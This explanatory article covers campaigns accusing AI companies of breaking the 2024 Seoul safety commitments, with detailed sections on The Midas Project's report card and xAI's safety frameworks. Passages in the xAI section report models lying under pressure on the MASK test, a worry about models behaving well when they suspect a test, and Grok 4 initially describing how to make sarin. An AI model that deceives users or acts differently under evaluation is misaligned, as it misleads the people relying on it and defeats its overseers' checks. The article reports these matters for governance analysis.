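# Activist campaigns that accuse AI developers of breaking AI summit pledges

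## The summit pledges and how campaigners use them

Since 2025, campaign groups, watchdogs and members of the British parliament have accused AI companies of breaking safety promises they made at the AI Seoul Summit. The promises are in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), a document of under a thousand words that the British and South Korean governments announced at the summit on 21 May 2024. The commitments are voluntary and nobody can enforce them, so the accusers seek publicity and news coverage through report cards, open letters and protests.

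Seoul was the second meeting in a series. The British government held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Sunak (2023), then the British prime minister, announced in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that South Korea and France would host the next two. The French summit was in Paris in February 2025. At Bletchley, Britain also launched the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the best existing capability. The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and is called UK AISI for short.

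### What the signatories promised

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul summit pledges. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine from the United States (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Google's signature covers its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai joined just before the Paris summit.

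AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the original text. The text has a preamble followed by eight numbered commitments, grouped under three outcomes.

| Outcome | No. | What the signatory undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manage risks effectively | I | Assess the risks of its frontier models across their life cycle |
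| | II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and check whether a model has crossed them |
| | III | Explain how it will find and apply measures that keep risks within the thresholds |
| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold |
| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of the above |
| 2. Be accountable | VI | Adhere to I–V, and assign people and resources to that task |
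| 3. Be transparent to outsiders | VII | Tell the public how it is implementing I–VI |
| | VIII | Explain what part outsiders play in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework |

The easiest promise to check is in the preamble. Signatories promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" and to do so "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, which levels of risk it will not accept and what it does when a model reaches them. No other promise in the document has a deadline. When the Paris summit opened, anyone could check whether a company had such a policy on its website, though people can still dispute whether a thin or unfinished document counts as a safety framework.

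Under commitment I, signatories "will" assess the risks of their frontier models, "including before deploying that model or system". The wording on outside testing is much softer. Signatories "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators, their home governments and other bodies that those governments consider suitable. A footnote defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which is the United States for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. UK AISI could still count as an independent evaluator, or as a body that the US government considers suitable, but an American company does not break commitment I merely by keeping a model from the institute.

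Commitment IV contains the strongest promise in the document, and the one that made the headlines. Signatories promise that, "in the extreme", they will neither build nor release a model if "mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". Sloan (2024) pointed out in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* that the agreement defined no specific thresholds. Each company sets its own, with input from governments and others "as appropriate", and judges whether its model has reached them. This is probably the hardest promise in the document to prove broken, because an outsider could do so only if the company had published both a clear threshold and a test result showing that its model had crossed it.

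Most complaints about missing or late safety reports rest on commitment VII, in which signatories promise to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above". A wide exception lets companies withhold details if publishing them would add to the risk or give away "sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit for society, and each company judges this for itself. They should still share the withheld detail with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

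Commitment VIII obliges a signatory to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing its risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to it. Because of the words "if at all", a company that gave outsiders no access to a model could keep this promise by publishing a sentence that says so. A company that does not say whether it used outside testers is in a weaker position than one that admits it used none.

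In the preamble, the signatories also affirm a list of current best practices, including internal and external red-teaming (having testers attack a model to find its weaknesses) and a promise to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable uses. That promise is the closest the document comes to requiring a model card, which some companies call a system card. This is a report on a model and its safety tests that a company publishes alongside the model.

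### What the text leaves out

The document sets no deadline for a company to publish its report on a particular model. Commitment I puts the risk assessment before deployment, but commitment VII, on telling the public about it, gives no date. A company that releases a model in March and publishes its safety tests in April can therefore say that it has kept both commitments. Campaigners can answer that transparency is of little use once millions of people are using the model. That is a reasonable interpretation of the purpose of commitment VII, but it is not written in the document.

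The text also does not define "deployment", although commitments I and IV both depend on the word. Companies often open a model to the public under a label such as "experimental" or "preview" before they announce a full release, and the text does not specify whether the duty to assess applies at the first step or the second. Both gaps came up in 2025 in the dispute over Google's late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

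However, the document includes a general provision that signatories' approaches to the commitments "may evolve in the future", provided they publicly explain the change and their reasons. So a company doesn't break its pledge merely by rewriting its safety framework, but it is much more open to that accusation if it quietly stops following the framework.

The text also names no monitor or penalty. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the UK government press release but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". In July 2025 a member of parliament asked what the government was doing to make signatories honour the Seoul commitments. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected them "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was discussing the major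 developers' frameworks with them, but did not mention inspections or consequences for companies that fell short (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

UK AISI is the nearest thing to a monitor, but it was not set up as one. It has described itself as "not a regulator", and it tests only models that developers volunteer. It had tested more than 30 by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but the government is reluctant to say which. In April 2024 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the House of Commons that the list was "highly commercially sensitive information", as Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024) records. In January 2026 another minister declined to give a "running commentary" when asked whether the institute had received early access to the newest models of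 four American companies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The government does sometimes disclose which models the institute has tested. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released its model Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* recounts that a government spokesperson responded by pointing out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute is best placed to know whether outside testing took place, but it usually won't tell campaigners, so they depend on leaks or on the company they are accusing.

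### Naming and shaming

Campaigners have no regulator to appeal to, so they rely on naming and shaming. They say publicly that a company has broken a standard, hoping that damage to its reputation will make it comply. The tactic needs an audience whose opinion the company cares about, such as customers, employees, investors or lawmakers who might otherwise write binding rules. It also needs a standard that the audience accepts. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the Seoul commitments to provide one, saying in the UK government press release that they would "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety".

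Campaigns that accuse AI companies of breaking their summit pledges use a method known in political science as "accountability politics", which means holding powerful actors to principles they have already endorsed. *Activists Beyond Borders* (Keck and Sikkink, 1998) describes the method in its study of activist networks that work across national borders, from the anti-slavery movement to the human rights campaigns of late twentieth-century Latin America. Once a government has signed a human rights declaration, its critics can judge it by that declaration, whatever its reasons for signing. Such networks rely more on information than on money or votes, as Carnegie (2000) noted in a summary of the book, because someone has to find out what the powerful actor did and make it known.

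An accusation of this kind has four parts:

- **The text:** the words that the company accepted.
- **The act:** what the company did or failed to do, with a date.
- **The evidence of a breach:** the reason to think that the act contradicts the words, once the exceptions and undefined terms have had their due.
- **The demand:** what the company should do now.

Campaign material tends to merge the claim about what a company did with the claim that this broke a pledge. It may be beyond dispute that a company published no safety report on the day of a release, but whether this broke a promise depends on what "public transparency" requires and by when. Campaigners' demands can also go further than the text of the pledge. A campaigner may cite commitment VII and then ask for publication on the day of release, which would be a sensible rule, but no company agreed to it at Seoul.

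A company cannot easily dismiss a standard as extreme or unworkable once it has agreed that the standard is reasonable, which gives campaigners a reason to build on an old promise rather than a new demand. Critics can also quote what companies said about the commitments. Google DeepMind's general counsel, Tom Lue, said at the time that they would "help establish important best practices". A broken promise is a simpler story for a newspaper than a disagreement over AI policy. It can also bring in allies who would not support the campaigners' larger aims, since a member of parliament does not need a view on the future of AI to think that companies should keep their promises to the government.

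Campaigners cannot use this method against companies that never signed, and a signatory can cite the phrase "as appropriate" to argue that it kept its pledge. In the longer term, punishing companies over their pledges may lead them to make fewer or vaguer ones. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described a shift of roughly that sort, with OpenAI and Anthropic putting their effort into closer relationships with testing bodies. That does not show that the accusations caused the shift, since companies had their own commercial and political reasons to prefer looser arrangements.

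The first accusation of this kind came in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, and concerned Bletchley. *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), a report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, notes that Politico reported that month that only Google DeepMind had let UK AISI test an unreleased model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not. The AI Security Institute mentioned only one model tested before deployment in May 2024, and the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, quoted Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark calling such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The lack of access therefore looks real, but it is much less certain that any company broke a promise. Sunak had announced a "landmark agreement" to test models before release, but the UK government's record of the session, *Safety Testing* (2023), contains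 no undertaking by any company to hand its models to Britain. The committee still asked the government to name any developer that had refused.

### PauseAI and The Midas Project

Two organisations with different aims have made many of the accusations since then. PauseAI, a campaign group organised as a federation of national and local chapters, seeks a worldwide moratorium. According to its *Theory of Change*, the halt should last until people have learned to build frontier models safely and the work is under democratic control. Its British branch, PauseAI UK, has written that campaigners face "large short-term incentives to water down our demands" and that having the demand in its name helps it resist them. The branch is small, and at the time of the review *One year of PauseAI UK*, it had funding only until the middle of 2026.

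PauseAI asks companies to honour the Seoul commitments, although these require far less than it wants. The commitments let each company continue frontier development as long as it judges the risks to be below its own thresholds, so a company could keep all eight without ever pausing. PauseAI most likely uses them anyway because it has something to gain whether or not companies comply. If companies won't keep even a mild voluntary promise, the case for binding rules gets stronger.

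The Midas Project, an American nonprofit, calls itself a watchdog and says it works to "monitor tech companies" and raise awareness of corner-cutting. Its executive director, Tyler Johnston, has discussed applying the animal rights movement's watchdog tactics to AI companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*. The approach is to make incremental progress by singling out the companies that lag furthest behind and pressing them to catch up with the rest of the industry. The Seoul commitments are close to ideal for this because twenty companies made the same promises and can be compared. When The Midas Project graded the signatories in February 2025, Johnston called the commitments "an extraordinary step forward" and said it was time for each company "to follow through", according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report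 from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

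## The Midas Project's report card on the Seoul signatories

In its first major campaign, the Midas Project asked Cognition, a startup building an autonomous coding agent called Devin, to publish a policy on how it tested for dangerous capabilities. Cognition had never promised one and did not reply to the group's emails. The Seoul signatories were an easier target because they had promised a safety framework by a set date.

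Tyler Johnston announced the Seoul Commitment Tracker, a website with a report card on each company's policy, on the forum LessWrong on 10 February 2025, the first official day of the Paris summit. Nine days later, The Midas Project published the results in a press release, which the Journal of Cyber Policy reposted. Ten of the sixteen companies had failed to "publicly fulfill every component" of the commitment. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

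*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that the tracker found six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Someone who saw only the headline figure could easily think that the last two groups, ten companies in all, had ignored the pledge. The grades don't follow compliance very closely, since none of the six companies that had fully met the commitments on this count got more than a B-.

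### What the grades measured

Johnston asked readers not to take the grades "too seriously". He called them "one opinionated take on the quality of the commitments as written" and, where there was evidence, on whether the company had put them into practice. Each grade therefore covered whether a framework existed, how good it was and sometimes whether the company followed it. Johnston did not explain in the announcement how much each counted. The Midas Project did not include his caution in its press release.

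Outsiders seldom get evidence of how a company follows its framework, so most of the tracker's verdicts probably rested on what the companies had written. Johnston had recently discussed some such evidence about OpenAI. In January 2025 the company edited its system card for the model o1 to acknowledge that outside red-teamers had tested a near-final version, not the one it released. OpenAI said the later changes were small and the earlier results still applied. Johnston complained that the company had made the edits quietly, leaving a "last updated" date of 5 December on the page.

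Johnston was a volunteer and board member for PauseAI when he launched The Midas Project, and he disclosed this at the time. His role is a reason to be careful with the grades for quality, which depend on his opinion, but it doesn't affect whether a company had a framework on its website.

### Anthropic's B- and Mistral's missing framework

Anthropic had published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, well before the deadline. The Midas Project credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with addressing specific risks that AI safety experts had warned about, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously or deceiving people. Its main complaint was that every company's risk thresholds were vague and incomplete.

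*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, quotes a fairly good threshold from a later version of Anthropic's policy. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is much more definite than a promise to avoid severe harm because it specifies both a capability and a type of user. It still leaves Anthropic to decide how much help is significant.

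A few months after the grading, Johnston raised a narrower worry about the same policy. As he understood it, a model that could replace a junior AI researcher would require no protections against misuse beyond those Anthropic already had, although Anthropic would have to make a case that the model was not misaligned. None of this breaches the Seoul commitments, which let each company choose its own thresholds. The difference between a B- and an A reflected Johnston's judgment of the framework's quality.

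The judgment on Mistral AI, one of three companies that the press release singled out, was much simpler because there was no framework to assess. Mistral was still missing from METR's list of frameworks in December 2025, and it had not set out the thresholds and responses that commitments II to IV require. The press release did not list the companies that received an F, but Mistral was almost certainly among them, because exactly six of the original sixteen signatories are missing from METR's list. Mistral may well test its models carefully in private, but it had promised to publish a framework.

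### The conditions in Meta's and Google's frameworks

The Midas Project counted Meta among the ten even though Meta had published a framework shortly before the deadline. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, an entry on the policy-monitoring website ConductAtlas, quotes Meta describing the document as "in line with the commitment we made" at Seoul.

Before he launched the tracker, Johnston had objected to a condition in the framework's security section. Meta committed to limit access to a small number of experts and to protect the model against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston wrote that, with a disclaimer like that, a company might as well promise a million-dollar check to anyone who asked for one. He took the clause to mean that Meta would act only if it was in Meta's interest, as any company would without such a commitment.

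However, the condition applies to Meta's security measures, not to its promise to stop. METR quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the danger. Together, the two passages are compatible with commitment IV, since a company that finds adequate security too expensive can still halt development. The problem is that the wording doesn't rule out Meta treating whatever security is commercially practicable as adequate.

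Google's condition is harder to reconcile with the pledge. In its framework, Google described certain mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google argued that some protections do society much less good unless every company with a comparable model applies them. This argument has some merit, since if only one company guards its model well, a thief can steal a similar one elsewhere. But it is an argument against making the pledge at all, because each signatory agreed at Seoul to keep the risks of its own models below its own thresholds, whatever its competitors did.

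Johnston asked sarcastically whether he had missed some language in the commitments that let companies abandon them "if others are doing worse". The commitments contain no such language. Google could cite the provision that lets a company's approach evolve, and say that it had given the required explanation in advance. It had also only reserved a right and had not used it. Google would break commitment IV if it went ahead with a model above its threshold without the necessary mitigations, and Johnston did not accuse it of that. He accepted that stating intentions in public was useful and might help lawmakers turn them into rules later, but he asked companies to label such statements as intentions.

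### Missing frameworks and weak frameworks

The pledge fully supports the charge that a company has no framework, but gives much less support to criticism of a weak one, because it lists what a framework should cover without setting a standard for how well. A critic of a weak framework therefore has to show that it omits a listed topic entirely.

METR's comparison is useful for that purpose because it records which elements each framework contains without grading them. Nine of the twelve frameworks on its list have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Cohere's is the only one with none of the three. It covers risks including malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, while most of the others concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. A company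 could in principle define an intolerable risk without referring to a model's capabilities, so a missing capability threshold does not prove a breach of commitment II. Even so, the accusation that a company's published framework does not meet the pledge's requirements would be stronger against Cohere than against Meta.

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, also put Cohere last. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria, supporting each score with a quotation and a reason. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere got 8% and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers adapted their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and no company promised at Seoul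 to meet those standards. They also acknowledged that low scores might be natural in such a young field.

Their findings do support Johnston's complaint about vagueness. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions like pausing development, and several measured risk relative to their competitors. Meta's thresholds, for example, depend on whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger seems to count for less if another company's model also poses it. Stelling and colleagues noted that such wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. A company can therefore make a breach harder to prove by writing a vaguer framework, and the pledge does little to prevent this.

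The pledge requires a company that changes its published framework to explain the change publicly. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had concluded by July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Before calling this a breach of the Seoul text, a critic would need to compare each change with the company's explanation for it.

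*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues for the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, scored sixteen companies on an earlier set of promises to the US government, using a method that relies less on the grader's opinion. It turned 30 word-for-word extracts from the commitments into yes-or-no questions and answered them using only what each company itself had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each extract if its documents showed that it had done what the extract described. OpenAI came top with 83%, Apple came last with 13% and the average was 54%.

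This method has weaknesses. A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without publishing it, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence. Some questions also require judgment, such as whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. But anyone can check the answers against the text of the pledge. A Seoul report card using this method would grade companies on whether they published a framework by 10 February, whether the document contains thresholds and whether it explains what happens when a model reaches one. Mistral would still fail. Anthropic would probably get close to full marks, so its B- came from a stricter standard than the companies had agreed to.

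### Who published, and who answered

The table sorts the twenty signatories by whether METR listed a framework for them in December 2025.

| | Original sixteen | Joined before Paris |
|---|---|---|
| On METR's list | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Not on the list | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai |

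Few companies seem to have caught up after the deadline. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) puts the number of companies with a framework at twelve in May 2025, and METR's total was the same in December. Ten of those companies were among the original sixteen, the same number that the tracker had found fully or partly compliant in February. xAI is the one clear latecomer, having had only a draft at the deadline and finished its framework afterwards. There is no sign that any original signatory with nothing to show in February had produced a framework by the end of the year, though one may have done so since.

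*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight signatories without a framework, including all three Chinese signatories, and says they failed to honour their commitment. That is debatable for IBM and Samsung, because both published material that they presented as a response to the Seoul commitments.

IBM published *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) on its website three days before the deadline. In the post, the company wrote that its approach to AI governance "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". The post describes IBM's ethics principles and a guide to its Granite models, which covers preparing data, training, testing for vulnerabilities and making improvements in response to feedback. IBM may have governed its models responsibly, but commitments II and IV require a threshold for severe risk and an account of when the company would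 hold a model back, and the post contains neither.

Samsung claims to have kept its promise. Its *AI Ethics* web page lists the announcement of a safety framework in February 2025 among the ways in which it "fulfilled its commitments", though it calls these the "Seoul AI Business Pledge" and not the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The five-page *AI Safety Framework* is organised around fairness, transparency and accountability. Its process for acquiring data, for example, includes checks on quality and privacy. METR presumably left it off its list because the list covers policies for evaluating and mitigating severe risks. That is a sensible reading of the pledge, which asked for a framework "focused on severe risks", but Samsung did publish a document called a safety framework in the month it was due.

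Companies like these might also object that the pledge is better suited to developers of the most powerful models. Wang and colleagues similarly thought some of the White House commitments were inappropriate for certain signatories, and recommended tailoring future ones. But the companies should have raised that objection before signing, and the promise to publish has no exception for those with less advanced models.

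Neither Johnston's posts nor the press release mentions a reply to the report card from any of the companies. Meta and IBM had described their policies as consistent with the Seoul commitments before the results came out, and Samsung's claim to have kept its pledge does not mention the tracker. Mistral, which the press release had named, was still scoring poorly in July 2026, when it came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

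## xAI's missed deadline and missing safety report

xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops the Grok models, had only a draft to show when the Paris summit opened. In its draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 10 February, the company wrote that it planned to release an updated version "within three months". From then on xAI had two deadlines. The summit's deadline was 10 February, and it came from the Seoul commitments. The other was 10 May, which xAI had set for itself, so missing it would not in itself break the Seoul pledge.

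### What the draft left out

The eight-page draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it excluded the models already in use and probably the next one too. According to a data disclosure in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a later version of the policy, training for both Grok 3 and Grok 4 began around September 2024.

The draft also set no actual thresholds. For six tests of biology and hacking knowledge, xAI gave the limit as "X%" with an example figure, such as 15% on a virology test, and said it would set the final figures in a future version. It acknowledged that its plans for loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, were "not yet fully developed".

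Kyle Wiggers reported for TechCrunch in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025) that The Midas Project objected to the draft's scope and its treatment of mitigations. The objection is fair. xAI did list some of the protective measures that commitment III requires it to explain, including training Grok to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its inputs and outputs, but only as examples of what it "may potentially utilize".

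xAI could reply that a draft is still a published framework, and that nothing in the Seoul text requires a final version. The limited scope is much harder to defend. Commitment I concerns the frontier models a company builds, and xAI had written a policy that exempted all of its own. It did better than Mistral, which published nothing, but it's hard to see how a policy with no thresholds and no current models could satisfy commitments I to IV.

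### The deadline of 10 May

xAI reissued the draft under the date of 20 February with the same three-month promise, so a generous reader could move the company's own deadline to 20 May. That makes little difference, because the finished framework did not appear until 20 August.

The Midas Project pointed out on 13 May that the deadline had passed, and TechCrunch covered its blog post the same day. xAI had not acknowledged the date on its official channels. The accusation was easy to check because xAI had given itself three months and no new version had appeared.

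Some accounts have confused the two deadlines. TechCrunch placed the Seoul summit in February 2025, but it had taken place nine months earlier, and xAI had published its draft for the Paris meeting. The technology blog 512 Pixels repeated the error by quoting the story in *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), which presents The Midas Project's findings, described the August framework as six months past xAI's "self-imposed deadline for the Seoul Commitments". The framework was six months past the summit's deadline but three months past xAI's own.

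### Grok 4 arrives without a model card

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported the omission for Fortune on 17 July and cited the Seoul commitments.

Because commitment VII sets no date, the lateness alone is weak evidence of a breach. xAI published a card for Grok 4 on 20 August, along with its finished framework. The company's longer record is more damaging. According to Stein-Perlman's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), the card was xAI's first for any model. It came fifteen months after the company affirmed, at Seoul, the practice of publicly reporting what its models can and cannot do. xAI released both Grok 2 and Grok 3 in that time.

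Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a watchdog that tracks leading AI companies' safety practices, wrote that Grok 4 had "no meaningful safety guardrails" when xAI released it. After xAI claimed in August to have added protections, he found that the model would still describe how to make the nerve agent sarin, though it had begun refusing by the time he published. These were one critic's quick tests, but they suggest that xAI released the model before adding important safeguards, which would be a more serious failing than a late report.

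In the first version of the card, as Stein-Perlman quotes it, xAI reported that UK AISI had tested Grok 4 and found that without safeguards it posed "a plausible risk" of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other models already in use. On 21 or 22 August xAI removed every mention of the institute without announcing the change, and left "Last updated: August 20" on the page. It kept the claim that third-party testing had shown Grok 4 to be less capable than a human professional at cyberattacks. Stein-Perlman did not know why xAI had made the edit.

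Outside testing evidently took place, but the deleted passage gives no date for it, so it doesn't show whether the testing came before the July release. The first version of the card explained the outsiders' role fairly well, as commitment VIII requires. The edited version cites a test without naming the tester, which makes it much harder to check.

### The limit on lying

In the finished *Risk Management Framework* (2025) of 20 August, xAI dropped the restriction to future models and set two numerical conditions for deployment. For chemical and biological weapons, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions that xAI wrote with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. For loss of control, it must have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

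MASK is a public test of whether a model lies under pressure. The tester asks a question twice, once neutrally to find out what the model believes and once in a setting that gives it a reason to answer differently. In an example that Stein-Perlman reproduces, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a prospective visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model has lied if it says yes to the visitor after saying no to the neutral version of the question.

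xAI calculates the rate as the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Evasive answers and refusals therefore count in the model's favour. Stein-Perlman gives the results for Grok 2 as 63% lies, 14% honest answers and 23% evasions and the like. A model could get under 50% by dodging more questions, without becoming any more honest.

He thought the limit was far too lenient and the test nearly irrelevant. MASK measures whether a model will lie under pressure from its instructions, but he was worried about a model that pursues its own goals and behaves well whenever it suspects a test. These criticisms concern the framework's quality and do not show a breach of the pledge. As written, the August version clearly improved on the draft because it had thresholds and applied to real models.

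The August version was weaker than the February draft in other ways. xAI deleted a sentence saying that safeguards were "adequate only if" a model's results fell within the stated thresholds, and wrote instead that it would "balance various factors" when deciding on a release. It also changed "would" to "may" in its statement about temporarily shutting down a system that was unjustifiably raising the risk of a catastrophe.

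xAI also abandoned the example limits on dangerous knowledge. Stein-Perlman's explanation was that xAI now relied on safeguards to make its models safe and no longer on their ignorance, at least in biology and chemistry. The old figures would have been awkward to keep. Within a week xAI was reporting that a new coding model had scored 28.7% on the virology test, against the draft's example limit of 15%, and had also passed the example limits on two of the other tests. The comparison is rough, since the figures were only examples and xAI had used just the text questions from a test that also includes images.

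### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50% limit

The coding model was Grok Code Fast 1. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, reports a 71.9% dishonesty rate on MASK. In a note at the end of the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman pointed out that this was well over the limit and that xAI had not directly acknowledged the violation.

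xAI did comment on the score. It wrote that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was for coding and the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible for the lying, since that training teaches the model to answer any question that does not express a clear intent to do something prohibited. Gallagher summarises xAI's position as being that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model, but xAI never argued that. It did not mention the threshold in the card at all.

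The comment is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the card, where xAI wrote that it ran most of the same tests as on Grok 4 because Grok Code Fast 1 "can be used as a general-purpose chat model". Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with a coding agent, which takes actions on a computer, than with a chatbot.

xAI had a better defence available in the last section of its framework. The company wrote there that for "a particular modality and/or type of release" the benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. A coding model could count as a type of release. Stein-Perlman, who argued that the limit applied "full stop, not conditional on capabilities or use case", did not address this passage. However, xAI's own example was quite different: giving a model with dangerous hacking skills to trusted parties who would use it for defence. If the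 passage also excuses a general release to software developers, xAI can waive its limit whenever it expects a model to be useful enough. xAI did not invoke the exception either, so the charge that it broke its own framework is very probably right.

Whether xAI also broke the Seoul pledge depends on commitment IV, the promise to hold back a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. Unusually, outsiders could test that promise, because xAI had published both a clear threshold and a result that crossed it. xAI's strongest reply would be that the result did not represent a severe risk. It judged the overall danger of losing control of the model to be low, partly because the model was weaker than Grok 4 in every dangerous skill xAI had measured. Stein-Perlman also thought the risk from misaligned models was very small for now, and that meeting the threshold would have been little evidence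 of safety.

xAI itself chose this threshold as its test of acceptable risk, so it can't easily reject the measure after one bad result. Read literally, xAI may not have broken commitment IV, which forbids release only when mitigations "cannot be applied", since xAI did not say whether it had tried to lower the rate. The accusation is still much stronger than a complaint about a late report because it rests on xAI's own figures.

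Nobody outside the company can check the other limit in the same way. The card reports that the model answered none of the harmful requests in xAI's standard refusal test, but gives no result for the restricted biology and chemistry questions.

The Information reported the violation about a month later under the headline "XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model", and credited AI Lab Watch with finding it. Stein-Perlman told the publication that xAI was "trying to do so quietly". The accusation is only partly fair, because xAI published the number itself but left out the limit that the number violated.

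Gallagher reports a figure of 49% for a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking. The article calls this an honesty rate but presumably means the share of lies, since it describes the score as just below the threshold. xAI may have worked to get under its limit after the criticism, or the model may simply have scored a little better.

### How the limits disappeared

xAI renamed its policy the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework in December 2025 and stated that it complied with SB 53, California's new law on AI transparency. It kept both numerical limits. It had now had four months to add an exception for coding models, if it thought that the MASK limit should never have applied to them, and it repeated the rule word for word. The general passage on benefits outweighing risks also stayed.

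| Version | Models covered | Limit on MASK dishonesty | Limit on answering restricted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (draft) | Future models not yet in development | Placeholder, "e.g. <50%" | None |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI's models, such as Grok | Less than 1 in 2 | Less than 1 in 20 |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI's models, such as Grok | Less than 1 in 2 | Less than 1 in 20 |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI's frontier models, such as Grok | None | None |

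Between the last two versions, Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February 2026, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Former OpenAI employees and several AI safety nonprofits wrote to prospective investors, warning that the market might not be fully accounting for the risks from xAI. They asked whether SpaceX would "adopt the safety and security practices upon which its peers are converging", according to Benzinga's *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh xAI Risks Ahead Of IPO*. SpaceX did not respond to Benzinga's request for comment.

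Benzinga's summary of the letter and the passages it quotes do not mention the Seoul commitments. As reported, the letter compared xAI with its competitors and appealed to investors' interest in pricing the shares correctly. It is part of the same effort to pressure xAI, but it is not evidence that campaigners used the summit pledge against the share offering.

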